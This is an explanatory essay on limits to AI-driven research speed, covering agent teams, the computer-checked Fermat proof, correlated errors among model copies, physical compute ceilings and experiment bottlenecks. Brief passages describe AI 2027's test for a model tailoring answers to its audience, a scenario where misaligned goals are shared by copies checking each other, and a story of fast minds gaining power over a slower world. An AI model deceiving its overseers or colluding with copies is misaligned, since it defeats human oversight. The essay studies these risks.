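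In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the size of the team instead. The title refers to Fred Brooks's book on why adding programmers to a late software project can make it later. They had teams of 1 to 32 agents build eight web applications, such as an online shop and a library catalogue. Tokens per agent fell until the team had about eight members and then rose.

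Wu and colleagues treat eight agents as the efficient team size, but their measure is a weak guide to productivity. Each increase in team size raised the total number of tokens used to build the same application, so eight agents used more than one. The result does show that the work of coordination eventually grows faster than the team. If every agent may talk to every other, 8 agents form 28 pairs, 32 agents form 496, and OpenBrain's 200,000 copies would form 20 billion. Any workforce of that size would need managers. When Wu and colleagues gave their agents fixed roles and sent most messages through a coordinator, quality and token use were about the same as in rival systems, but the work took longer.

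### Proofs that a computer can check

The largest successes of agent teams so far are in formalisation, rewriting a mathematical proof in a language that a computer can check line by line. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that in August 2026 dozens of copies of its model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days. Andrew Wiles had published the original proof in 1995, and mathematicians had expected formalising it to take years. The agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean, a proof-checking language, and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally suggested priorities, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal.

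The run used about six billion tokens of output. At Steinhardt's rate, 760 people would have to think without a break for 11 days to produce that many, which is about a hundred working years. The comparison seems reasonable in this case, because the human effort to formalise the theorem was already a multi-year project for a community of mathematicians.

Early attempts failed. The agents made some progress, then lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform from Columbia University. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia laboratory that helped build it, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Each agent could see from the tree which statements still needed a proof, and could use plain-language descriptions to find theorems that others had already proved.

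Prove2Me also kept each theorem's statement in a separate file from its proof, so an agent could rely on a theorem that nobody had proved yet, as long as another agent proved it eventually. In most projects, a step has to wait for the results it depends on. Here agents could work on the top, middle and bottom of the argument at once, which made the sequential share in Amdahl's formula unusually small.

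The arrangement also dealt with the errors that hurt the independent teams in Kim and colleagues' experiments. Lean rejects any faulty proof, so no agent could build on one by mistake, but an agent could still waste days trying to prove a false statement. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a day-by-day account of the run, says that other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones. Even the agents found progress hard to predict. On the morning of the fifth day, their shared plan allowed one to three weeks to finish a major component called Mazur's theorem, but they finished it that evening.

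In a smaller project, researchers at Anthropic used only three personal Claude subscriptions to formalise Vinogradov's three primes theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents worked together entirely through Prove2Me and finished in three days. Anthropic thinks people could formalise other major results on consumer subscriptions, given the right software around the model.

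Both projects had a known proof to follow. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem, called the result extraordinary. But he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it, only what formalisation can now do, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* (2026). AI has also produced new mathematics, for example in recent work on the Riemann hypothesis, but finding a new proof is harder to divide among researchers because nobody can draw the tree of statements in advance.

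The Fermat run also used dozens of agents, not hundreds of thousands. Going by tokens alone, the chips in Epoch AI's estimate could run almost 80,000 projects of that size at once, or somewhat fewer if Claude needs more computing per token than Kimi. Few fields could supply 80,000 problems with such clear goals and reliable checking. If the work could be divided perfectly, 80,000 times as many agents would have proved Fermat's Last Theorem in 12 seconds, but that is unlikely.

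### Shared knowledge and shared blind spots

A human research field contains people with different training, interests and prejudices, and one person often notices what another has missed. A million copies of one model have all learned from the same data. If the model has a false belief or overlooks a type of solution, every copy may do the same, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. Wu and colleagues note that earlier studies attributed the diminishing gains from adding agents to redundant answers and limited diversity.

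Statistics gives a way to measure the loss. Suppose N copies each estimate something, such as the chance that an experiment will work, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is r. A correlation of 0 means that the errors are unrelated, and 1 means that they are always the same. The average of all N estimates is then as accurate as the average of

N/(1 + (N − 1)r)

fully independent ones. As N grows, this approaches 1/r. If the correlation is only 5%, a million copies are worth no more than 20 independent advisers. The formula is Amdahl's law again, rearranged, with shared error in place of sequential work.

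The correlation depends on the kind of error. Copies of a model choose their words partly at random and work from different notes, so they do not all make the same careless mistakes. On the third day of the Fermat run, one agent pointed out that another had made a false claim about the denominators in a series, and the second agent checked, agreed and dropped its planned route. The next day, an agent found that a lemma another agent had expected to take days depended on a theorem that the project had estimated would take months. Copies can evidently correct one another's careless mistakes, but they may all share a misconception that came from training. Lean would have caught such a misconception in the Fermat project, but most research has no equivalent check.

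*AI 2027* includes a partial remedy that works only on copies. OpenBrain's staff ask the model the same question twice, wiping its memory in between and describing the purpose differently, and treat any disagreement as suspicious. This can expose a model that adjusts its answers to please its audience, but not a mistake that it makes every time. The scenario also shows the worst form of the problem, in which the flaw is in the model's goals and is shared by all the copies sent to check one another's work.

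The usual reply is that copies can share what they learn far better than people can. Steinhardt, who credits the argument to the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, says that copies with the same weights can each learn from their own work, then average the resulting weight changes and apply them to every copy. A million copies would gain more than 2,700 years of experience per day. Human experts take years to train, and much of what they know is never published. Genewein and colleagues expect such sharing to make a society of AI systems develop much faster than human culture. They caution that a record of someone else's experience may not be enough to learn how to make decisions.

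Copies share information much less perfectly while they are working. If 200,000 copies each think at 300 words per second, as in *AI 2027*, together they produce 60 million words, or about 600 books, every second. No copy could read more than a tiny fraction of that, so they would have to rely on summaries, as people do. The early Fermat attempts broke down over this problem, although every agent had the same weights.

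Sharing also makes the blind spots worse. The more often copies average what they have learned, the more alike they become and the more similar their errors are. A company could train groups of copies for different specialities, as Amodei suggests, or mix in models from other developers. But averaging changes to the weights works only between nearly identical copies, so adding variety reduces their ability to share.

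For work that a computer can check, a company should probably use identical copies, because a wrong answer wastes little more than the tokens spent on it. Identical copies are riskier for choosing which problems to work on, because a bad choice may take months to show and every copy may favour it. In *AI 2027*, this judgement, which researchers call taste, is one of the last skills the models acquire. By June 2027 in that scenario, OpenBrain's human researchers no longer write any code, but removing them would still slow its research by half.

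## How much computing could grow before reaching physical limits

A company that wants more from its artificial researchers can improve their software, use more efficient chips or build more chips. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates how much further each of these could go. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the gains from better software. If a company doubles its chips and also halves the computation needed for the same results, its effective compute rises fourfold.

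| Source of growth | Room, in orders of magnitude |
|---|---|
| Better software | 12 |
| Better chips, of the present kind | 2 |
| Better chips, of any kind that erases bits | 6 |
| More chips, with energy collected on Earth | 5 |
| More chips, with all the Sun's energy | 14 |

Gains from different sources multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Effective compute could grow by 12 orders of magnitude if AI improves only its own software, and by 18 if it also designs better chips. If it builds the chips too, the total is 23 using energy collected on Earth, or 32 using the Sun's whole output. Forethought calls this a rough research note and says it has less confidence than usual in the methods and conclusions. The estimates for chips and energy start from measured quantities, but the software estimate, the largest single one, is mostly guesswork.

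### Software

Forethought compares the computation a person needs to learn what an adult knows with the computation needed to train a future model, GPT-6. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10^24 FLOP in its first thirty years. Forethought assumes that training computation grows by the same factor from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it did from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which gives 10^29 FLOP for GPT-6. If each of the model's computations is as useful as one of the brain's, the model needs 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn, so its software could become more efficient by at least that factor.

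Both inputs are uncertain. Carlsmith's method of counting signals gives a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, so a lifetime of learning could take between 10^22 and 10^26 FLOP. That would leave three to seven orders of magnitude of room.

The training run of 10^29 FLOP is even more doubtful. It would keep about 14 million H100 chips busy for 100 days at 40% of their peak speed. Going by Epoch AI's count of Nvidia's newest chips, that is around two thirds of all the AI computing power that existed at the end of 2025. The actual GPT-6, which OpenAI has now released, almost certainly used far less. If 10^27 FLOP is enough to train a model that does research as well as people, the gap between its software and the brain is three orders of magnitude instead of five.

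It is also unclear whether a lifetime is the right comparison. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a sceptical EA Forum essay by a neuroscientist, suggests that evolution may have done much of the brain's training in advance, leaving only fine-tuning for the individual. But the human genome holds under a gigabyte, compared with perhaps 10^15 bytes in an adult brain, so evolution can't have supplied most of what a person knows. It may have supplied a very good way of learning, which an AI company would need to find only once.

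*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) provides the rest of the software figure, an estimate of how far learning could improve beyond the brain. It lists several possible gains. The brain has far more connections than a lifetime of experience can put to good use. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and better material could make learning 3 to 300 times more efficient. People also differ widely in ability, and they can share what they know only through language. Davidson and Houlden allow another factor of 3 to 30 for fundamental improvements to the way the brain learns. Their total is 4 to 10 orders of magnitude. Adding Forethought's five gives 9 to 15, with a midpoint of 12. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, a companion paper from Forethought, estimates that software could improve by 13 orders of magnitude.

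### Chips

Forethought measures the energy efficiency of chips in FLOP per joule. It estimates that present chips achieve 10^13 and that the ceiling is 3 × 10^19, which is the Landauer limit if each 8-bit FLOP requires ten bit erasures. That leaves room for about 6.5 orders of magnitude of improvement, or more with reversible computing.

Cannell and his critics argued over the assumption of ten erasures. The table applies the alternatives from their dispute to Forethought's starting point, with 500 bit operations per multiplication.

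| What limits the chip | Room above 10^13 FLOP per joule |
|---|---|
| Losses in ordinary chips (Epoch AI) | 200 times |
| 1 electronvolt for every bit operation | 1,250 times |
| One erasure for every bit operation, at the Landauer limit | 60,000 times |
| Ten erasures per FLOP, at the Landauer limit | 3 million times |

Epoch AI's figure applies to CMOS, the technology behind nearly all present processors. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu derived it in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (2023) by estimating the least energy such a chip could lose when its transistors switch, when its wires charge and discharge, and when current leaks through transistors that are supposed to be off. If efficiency doubles every two years, CMOS chips will reach the limit, a 200-fold improvement, in about 15 years. A three-million-fold improvement would take 43 years at the same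 pace and would need a kind of chip that nobody yet knows how to manufacture.

The 200-fold limit is therefore more useful for forecasts of the next decade. It could still be too low if engineers change the basic design. For example, Byrnes proposed running wires at much lower voltages than transistors, which would almost eliminate one of the three losses.

### Energy for more chips

Forethought uses the energy supply to estimate how many chips AI could run. It starts with data centres using 1 to 1.5% of the world's electricity and AI using 10 to 20% of that, or 0.1 to 0.3% of the total. It supposes that AI's share could grow a hundredfold, to between 10 and 30%, and that solar power on Earth could raise the energy supply 3,000-fold. Together these would give a 300,000-fold increase, or about 5.5 orders of magnitude, which Forethought rounds down to 5.

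Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, or roughly 1.6% of the world's electricity, according to the International Energy Agency. In its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, the agency projects 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 and attributes about three quarters of the increase to AI facilities. By Forethought's estimates of AI's share, AI used 50 to 100 terawatt-hours in 2025, so the projection implies growth of five to nine times in five years. Under policies that governments have already announced, AI would use up most of one order of magnitude of its remaining room for growth by 2030.

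The 3,000-fold increase is very generous. Increasing electricity generation alone by that factor would bring it to about 10^16 watts. Solar panels that convert a quarter of the sunlight they receive average around 50 watts per square metre, so they would have to cover some 200 million square kilometres, about 40% more than all the land on Earth. A civilisation that wanted to keep most of its land for other uses would probably be limited to about a tenth of that power.

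By contrast, Forethought's figure for the whole Sun, 14 orders of magnitude, is too low. AI uses an average of 3.5 to 10 gigawatts of the world's electricity, and the Sun gives out 4 × 10^26 watts, so AI's power use could grow by nearly 17 orders of magnitude if it took all of the Sun's output. Forethought gets 14 partly because it leaves most of the energy for other uses, and partly because it multiplies a share of electricity by a growth factor for all energy.

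At 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule, a swarm of computers that used all the Sun's light would perform about 10^46 FLOP/s. If each 8-bit FLOP takes 500 bit operations, Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop could perform about 10^48 FLOP/s, roughly 90 times as many. Forethought's limits are much stricter than those set by quantum mechanics because they cover only machines made of ordinary matter that run on sunlight and erase bits.

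### Disputes about the software ceiling

Most of the criticism of Davidson and Houlden's estimate appeared in the comments on their post. One commenter asked why fundamental improvements to the brain's way of learning should be worth a factor of 3 to 30 rather than 300 or 3 million. The commenter argued that physical limits such as Landauer's barely constrain the answer, and that a 40-page paper with a statistical simulation could give readers the impression that something else constrains it.

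Tom Davidson of Forethought largely agreed about that number. He had asked various people how much improvement over the brain they thought was possible, then had others review the results, and he accepted that the true uncertainty was much wider than his range. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's claim about how big the explosion would be. But he did not accept that the paper contained no evidence about the explosion's size, because the interviews had identified several large improvements over the brain when they could have identified none. He also argued that ten orders of magnitude is a lot by historical standards, so research might well stop producing gains before computing had grown that much.

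The paper's upper estimates added up to 12 orders of magnitude, which it cut to 10 because the total seemed extreme. Another commenter added up the same estimates and got 14. The main historical reason for the cut was that Epoch AI had not found gains in training efficiency much larger than two orders of magnitude. The commenter pointed out that those measurements track how little computation a company needs to reproduce an old model, such as GPT-2. They don't measure how much better a model the company can now train with the old amount of computation, where there may be more to gain. The cost of transistors fell by about eight orders of magnitude between 1969 and 2005.

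Davidson accepted the arithmetic and agreed that the historical argument was weaker than he had thought. He replied that early transistors were much worse than anything evolution had produced, whereas this estimate starts from the brain. He then reran the simulation with an upper limit of 16 instead of 10. The chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into one year hardly changed, but the chance of fitting in more than ten years rose from about 15% to about 25%.

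Other critics doubted that one number could describe software at all. A method that makes training a hundred times cheaper need not make the finished model run any faster, and neither gain is the same as better ideas. Davidson converts better ideas into an equivalent number of extra copies of a researcher. He bases the ratio on how much faster slightly more capable people work, then assumes it holds far above the human range. He admits this is a large source of uncertainty. He also called data one of the biggest weaknesses of his model, which counts better data as software even though AI systems may not find another source as rich as the internet.

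The critics seem right that physics puts almost no useful limit on software. The brain is an existing example for the part of the estimate up to its own efficiency, though the size of that part is uncertain. The rest depends on judgement, and there is no measurement to support choosing 12 orders of magnitude over 6 or 20.

### An assumed limit that fell

In October 2026 the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely trusted limit on algorithms, turned out to be wrong. It concerned 3-SAT, a logic problem in which a program receives a list of conditions, each on three yes-or-no variables, and must decide whether any choice of values satisfies them all. With n variables, there are 2^n possible choices. According to the hypothesis, any program needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest cases, where c is some fixed number above zero, so each extra variable multiplies the work by at least a constant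 factor on average. Computer scientists had never proved this, but they had based many other results on it.

OpenAI's AI found a method that takes only 2^o(n) steps, so the exponent grows more slowly than n. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), after an internal Claude model found the main algorithm without human help.

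A calculation shows how much such a limit can matter. If a swarm of computers used all the Sun's power at the Landauer limit, with one erasure per step, for as long as the universe has existed, it would complete about 6 × 10^64 steps, or 2^215. That would be enough to guarantee solving problems with up to 215 variables by trying every choice of values. The best earlier algorithms took about 1.31^n steps for n variables, which would raise the maximum to around 560. With those algorithms, using 10^14 times as much energy would add only about 120 variables.

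With an algorithm that takes 2^o(n) steps, each doubling of the energy tends to add more variables than the last. The Sun's output and the Landauer limit don't change, but the same energy is eventually enough to solve much larger problems.

The result concerns the hardest cases of very large problems, so it may not speed up any program in use, and it doesn't directly affect how efficiently a neural network can learn. It does weaken one argument for a low limit on software improvement. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* argued that the largest gains in algorithms come early, and gave the example of sorting, where programmers went from BubbleSort in 1956 to the far faster QuickSort in 1959 and have made only small improvements since. The gain on 3-SAT came after people had studied the problem for half a century. The writer had already called the point about algorithms the weakest of the essay's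 five.

### How a ceiling slows growth

Computing could grow slowly even if its physical limits are far away. Forethought warns that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before physics does. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* predicts that growth will level off within about a factor of ten of human knowledge, mainly because new knowledge has to come from slow experiments. A commenter also expected growth to level off, but far above human ability, because neurons are slow and a human brain has to fit through the birth canal. The numbers in Forethought's estimate are compatible with both positions.

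How soon a ceiling matters depends on how growth slows on the way to it. Suppose the ceiling on software is 12 orders of magnitude away, and that software at first improves tenfold every month. On an ordinary S-curve, growth slows in proportion to the fraction of the maximum already reached. After 11 orders of magnitude the software is at a tenth of its maximum, so it is still growing at 90% of its original rate. Growth might instead slow in proportion to the number of orders of magnitude already gained. If x is that number, the gain per month is

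1 − x/12

so growth has fallen to half its original rate by the time x reaches 6. The table compares the two rules, and also shows the second with the ceiling at 16.

| Orders of magnitude gained | S-curve, ceiling at 12 | Second rule, ceiling at 12 | Second rule, ceiling at 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 months | 3.5 months | 3.3 months |
| 6 | 6.0 months | 8.3 months | 7.5 months |
| 9 | 9.0 months | 16.6 months | 13.2 months |
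| 11 | 11.0 months | 29.8 months | 18.6 months |

Raising the ceiling barely changes how long the first three orders of magnitude take, but it shortens the time to reach 11 by nearly a year. In Davidson's second simulation, a higher ceiling likewise had little effect on the chance of a modest explosion but clearly raised the chance of a very large one.

Takeoff models include a feedback loop in which better AI does more of the research. In Davidson and Houlden's model, the outcome depends heavily on r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort behind it doubles. Progress speeds up while r is above 1 and slows once r falls below 1. They estimate that r starts between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. It must be zero at the ceiling, because more research can't improve the software there. If r fell in a straight line from 1.2 to zero over 12 orders of magnitude, it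 would drop below 1 after two. If it started at 2, it would stay above 1 for six.

Davidson and Houlden's simulation holds computing power constant and begins with AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. They estimate about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, but only about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. When a commenter asked about growth in computing power, Davidson estimated that it would make the later stages two to three times faster but would not lead to much more progress overall.

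*GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of how automation affects growth, includes a limit on hardware efficiency. Users can change this limit, along with the returns to research and the difficulty of automating every task.

### What the forecasts of November 2026 assume

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, bases its forecasts partly on a model that also has a ceiling. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes takeoff as ending when AI levels off at "the limits of intelligence". The model focuses on research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. A researcher at the level of the best in a thousand has 3.7 times the taste of a median one, and AI's taste improves as its effective compute grows, up to a limit. Because this limit is on taste, it can't be compared directly with Forethought's ceiling, which is measured in orders of magnitude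 of computing.

The group reports that this limit slows progress somewhat but usually has little effect on the time needed to reach superintelligence. This is unsurprising because the model defines superintelligence as exceeding the best humans by twice as much as they exceed the median professional. That gap is large in human terms but may be a small part of what physics allows. The model includes growth in computing power but not AI's own contribution to designing and building chips.

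The group's earlier method did not require estimating a ceiling. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* estimated that people would need 19 years to get from AI that matches the best human researchers to AI that is vastly better than them. It then assumed that AI would do the work 25 times as fast as people at the start of that period and 250 times as fast at the end, which cuts the 19 years to about three months. It estimated that the next step, to superintelligence, would take people 95 years, with an 80% range from 2.4 years to a million.

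In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. They set the amount of effective compute needed to automate coding by extrapolating how much AI already speeds up programmers. In November they and three co-authors moved their forecasts sharply earlier, mainly because METR, a group that evaluates AI models, had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone is multiplying the pace of progress by 1.7. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of this happening by then had been less than 4%.

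They used several methods to forecast when a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without any AI.

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the trend in how much AI speeds up staff, by their own account | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated | Late 2027 |
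| Extend the speedup that AI gains with each point on a general ability index | July or December 2027 |
| Run the full model, keeping only cases that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

All the authors now expect this milestone in 2027, and give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They assume nobody deliberately slows development by much. They also rely heavily on one estimate for one company, and METR would not have been surprised by an overall acceleration anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the simple methods leave out further acceleration as AI automates more of the research, which would bring the date forward, but they also leave out any new bottleneck that would interrupt recent trends.

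Physical limits have little bearing on these forecasts. Davidson treats a year of progress at the recent pace as about a tenfold increase in effective compute. At 1.7 times that pace, effective compute would grow about a hundredfold between the November forecast and the end of 2027. A ceiling on computing could prevent that growth only if Forethought's estimate were wrong by a factor of billions.

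## Research that has to wait for experiments

Physical limits on computing are too remote to slow AI in the next few years, but the time experiments take could. A fast mind might design a drug trial in a minute, but the patients would still take years to recover or relapse. How much fast thinking speeds up a project depends on how much of the project is spent waiting for physical processes like these.

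### How waiting limits the gain

Suppose a share f of a project's time is waiting and the rest is thinking, which a digital mind does s times as fast as a person. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

1/(f + (1 − f)/s)

Amdahl's law applies here, with waiting for experiments in place of sequential work. If 20% of a project's original time is waiting, faster thinking can speed the project up at most fivefold, because even instant thought would leave that waiting time unchanged.

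| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | 100 times | 10,000 times | Instant thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 9.8 | 83 | 476 | 500 |
| 2% | 8.5 | 34 | 49.8 | 50 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 | 5 |
| 67% | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy (2025) applies the formula to science. If AI does 40% of the work 90 times as fast, the whole job goes only about 65% faster. He calls the analysis simplistic, partly because it assumes the bottlenecks stay the same.

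That assumption matters a great deal. Researchers usually work in rounds, thinking for a while, running an experiment and then thinking about the result. If a project takes n rounds, each with a thinking time t and a wait w, its total length is

n(w + t/s)

A project with 20 rounds, each with eight weeks of thinking and a two-week experiment, takes a person 200 weeks. A mind that thinks instantly needs 40, which is the fivefold gain in the table. If it also chooses its experiments well enough to need only five rounds, it finishes in 10 weeks, 20 times faster than the person. The fivefold cap holds only if the fast mind runs the same experiments as the person, one after another. Most of the disagreement about fast research is over how far the number of rounds (n) and the time each experiment takes (w) can fall.

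### Mathematics, AI research and drugs

Mathematics requires almost no waiting for the outside world, which helps explain why AI agents could formalise Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. But even tiny delays matter at very high speeds. If a mathematician spends five minutes of a 40-hour week, or 0.2% of the time, waiting for a computer, speeding up only the mathematician's thinking can make the work at most about 500 times faster. With a millionfold speedup in thinking, the mathematician would spend more than 99.9% of the project waiting for the computer.

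AI researchers have to wait for chips to run their experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used 90% of its research computing on experiments and 10% on the final training of its products. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes a researcher on Google's Gemini models who guessed that ten times the computing would make the Gemini programme about five times faster.

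The longest training runs also now last three months or more, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. If a company releases a new model every nine months and spends three of them on the main training run, it could release models at most three times as often, even if all the other work took no time. Chan and colleagues say developers can get around this limit by continuing to improve a model after its main training, or by using more efficient methods that reach the same ability with a shorter run. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better algorithms have made experiments more efficient in the past, so the waits might keep shrinking as research advances. Nobody has direct evidence of how short they can get.

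Drug development involves the longest wait. The industry group BIO reported in 2021 that a drug takes an average of 10.5 years to get from its first human trial to approval. Safety tests take 2.3 years, early tests of whether the drug works take 3.6, large confirming trials take 3.3, and regulatory review takes 1.3. Laboratory work and animal tests commonly take about five years before that. If fast minds did this early work instantly but human trials and approval took as long as they do now, developing a drug would take 10.5 years instead of 15.5, which is about 1.5 times as fast.

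COVID vaccines show that design can take up very little of a project's time, and that the wait for trials can be shortened a great deal. In January 2020 Moderna and its government partners settled the design of their vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome, so faster thinking at that stage could have saved only two days. American regulators authorised the vaccine that December, after about nine months of human trials and review instead of ten years. Money, overlapping trial phases and the large number of infected people shortened the trials and review.

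### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei expects much larger gains in medicine than 1.5. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, argues that economists should study the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task once other things run short. He names five things that limit those returns:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at a fixed rate, and many experiments have to build on earlier ones.
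- **The need for data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- **Intrinsic complexity.** In a chaotic system small errors grow exponentially, so far more computing gives only slightly longer forecasts.
- **Constraints from people.** These include laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials.
- **Physical laws.** One example is the minimum energy needed to erase a bit.

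Amodei thinks these limits will constrain AI at first, but that it will increasingly find ways around them, for example by inventing a test on cells that replaces one on live animals. He guesses that powerful AI would make biology's most important discoveries at least ten times as fast, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

He bases this on past progress in biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of that progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long searches. Many could also have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes.

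Amodei is very sceptical of a hundred years of progress in one year, because too many experiments would have to work the first time. But he is open to a thousand years of progress in 5 to 10. These positions are compatible if each result requires waiting but many projects can run at once. He also expects trials to get shorter, since much of their length comes from testing drugs that barely work. The number of patients a trial needs falls with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works five times as well needs about a twenty-fifth as many.

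Some readers thought Amodei too cautious. A commenter on the forum page *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* did not see how anyone could be confident that most of the bottlenecks he described were unavoidable, especially for AI far beyond human level. Amodei expects AI to keep improving but thinks other limits will matter more by then.

Amodei's tenfold figure is a guess, and the CRISPR example benefits from hindsight, because nobody can list the ideas scientists are overlooking today. The figure is more plausible for the number of discoveries than for the time to complete any one of them. Ageing is the hardest case. Amodei thinks AI might double the human lifespan within the decade, but notes that nobody would know by then whether it had.

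### When the slowest steps dominate

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the world over decades. They argue that inventing a method, building useful products from it, and getting people and organisations to adopt those products each have their own speed limit. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to rearrange their buildings and work around it. Developers of self-driving cars had to collect experience on real roads gradually because mistakes could kill people.

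They apply the same argument to new knowledge. Learning more about medicine or economic policy probably means experimenting on people or institutions, and societies will not and should not allow such experiments as fast as AI could propose them. This argument is strong for drugs and government, but it applies much less to a company that experiments on its own chips, where the only limits are budget and time.

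The economist Benjamin Jones models the effect of bottlenecks in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). He treats research as a set of tasks, and progress as an average of how much gets done on each. An enormous improvement in one task greatly raises an ordinary average, but a harmonic mean is held down by the slow tasks. Under a harmonic mean, if two tasks matter equally and one becomes infinitely productive, progress only doubles. Jones thinks the harmonic mean is about right for a typical field, based on his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor on how team members' abilities combine in hundreds of fields.

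About a third of research spending goes on things other than staff. If machines became infinitely good at all the tasks this money pays for, progress would speed up by a factor of 1.5 because those tasks would no longer hold back the rest, and by another factor of 1.5 because the money saved could go to the remaining tasks. Together, these effects would make progress 2.25 times as fast. The table gives Jones's results for this and other cases.

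| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | Gain in the rate of progress |
|---|---|
| Half of the non-staff tasks | 1.44 |
| All non-staff tasks | 2.25 |
| All non-staff tasks and 25% of the staff's | 4 |
| All non-staff tasks and 90% of the staff's | 225 |

However brilliant AI is, it must take over about half of what human researchers do to speed up progress tenfold. Jones therefore argues that even millions of geniuses in Amodei's "country of geniuses" would not achieve that speedup if more than half of researchers' tasks cannot be done inside a computer. As evidence, he notes that his computer does in a minute a calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet his own field, economics, has not sped up by nearly as much.

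The difference between 4 and 225 in the table depends entirely on which tasks AI can do, so the model alone does little to narrow down the gain. Jones accepts that the gain could be enormous in pure mathematics or software. The model also assumes a fixed list of tasks, whereas Amodei expects AI to replace slow methods with quicker ones.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) criticises both sides for rarely working out how hard particular technologies would be to build. The essay accepts that automated research could quickly make AI far better than human experts, but questions the claim that those AI systems would then produce molecular machines or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. Epoch AI proposes choosing one technology, stating how many AI workers there are and how fast they think, and estimating how long they would need. The one public example it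 knows of is Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which he found could double in size in weeks with abundant robot labour.

Such estimates have sometimes worked. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated that liquid fuel could get a rocket into space, 41 years before one did. Epoch AI admits that it chose successful examples, and that the failures might look much worse. Still, this kind of estimate would replace a general argument about bottlenecks with a list of steps that people could check.

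### Learning more from fewer experiments

Yudkowsky's 2008 story *That Alien Message* argues that people badly underestimate how much a fast mind could learn from a little data. In the story, a civilisation of very intelligent humans receives a few images, years apart, from a much slower outside world. The humans use the time between images to work out that world's physics, and eventually gain power over its inhabitants. Yudkowsky says an ideal reasoner watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame.

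A digital mind might need little data to come up with a simple law as a hypothesis, because such a law takes few bits to state. Confirming the law is harder. Near the Earth's surface, for example, the relativistic corrections to Newton's theory are around one part in a billion, too small for any webcam to detect. A drug's side effects are even harder to work out, because they depend on thousands of details of human biology that no short law contains. More thought can narrow down the possibilities, but choosing between explanations that fit the existing observations equally well requires new data.

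A more modest version of Yudkowsky's claim now has experimental support. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments. The models competed with 24 human experts on eight problems in AI research, such as selecting training data. Each attempt could use one H100 chip for up to 40 hours. Contestants only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI system wrote and ran the code, so programming skill did not affect the comparison.

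The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, used experimental computing 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert on each problem, with a 95% range of 1.15 to 4.4. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123. If the same gain applied to the project of 20 rounds, a mind that thinks instantly would finish in about 17 weeks instead of 40, nearly 12 times as fast as the person.

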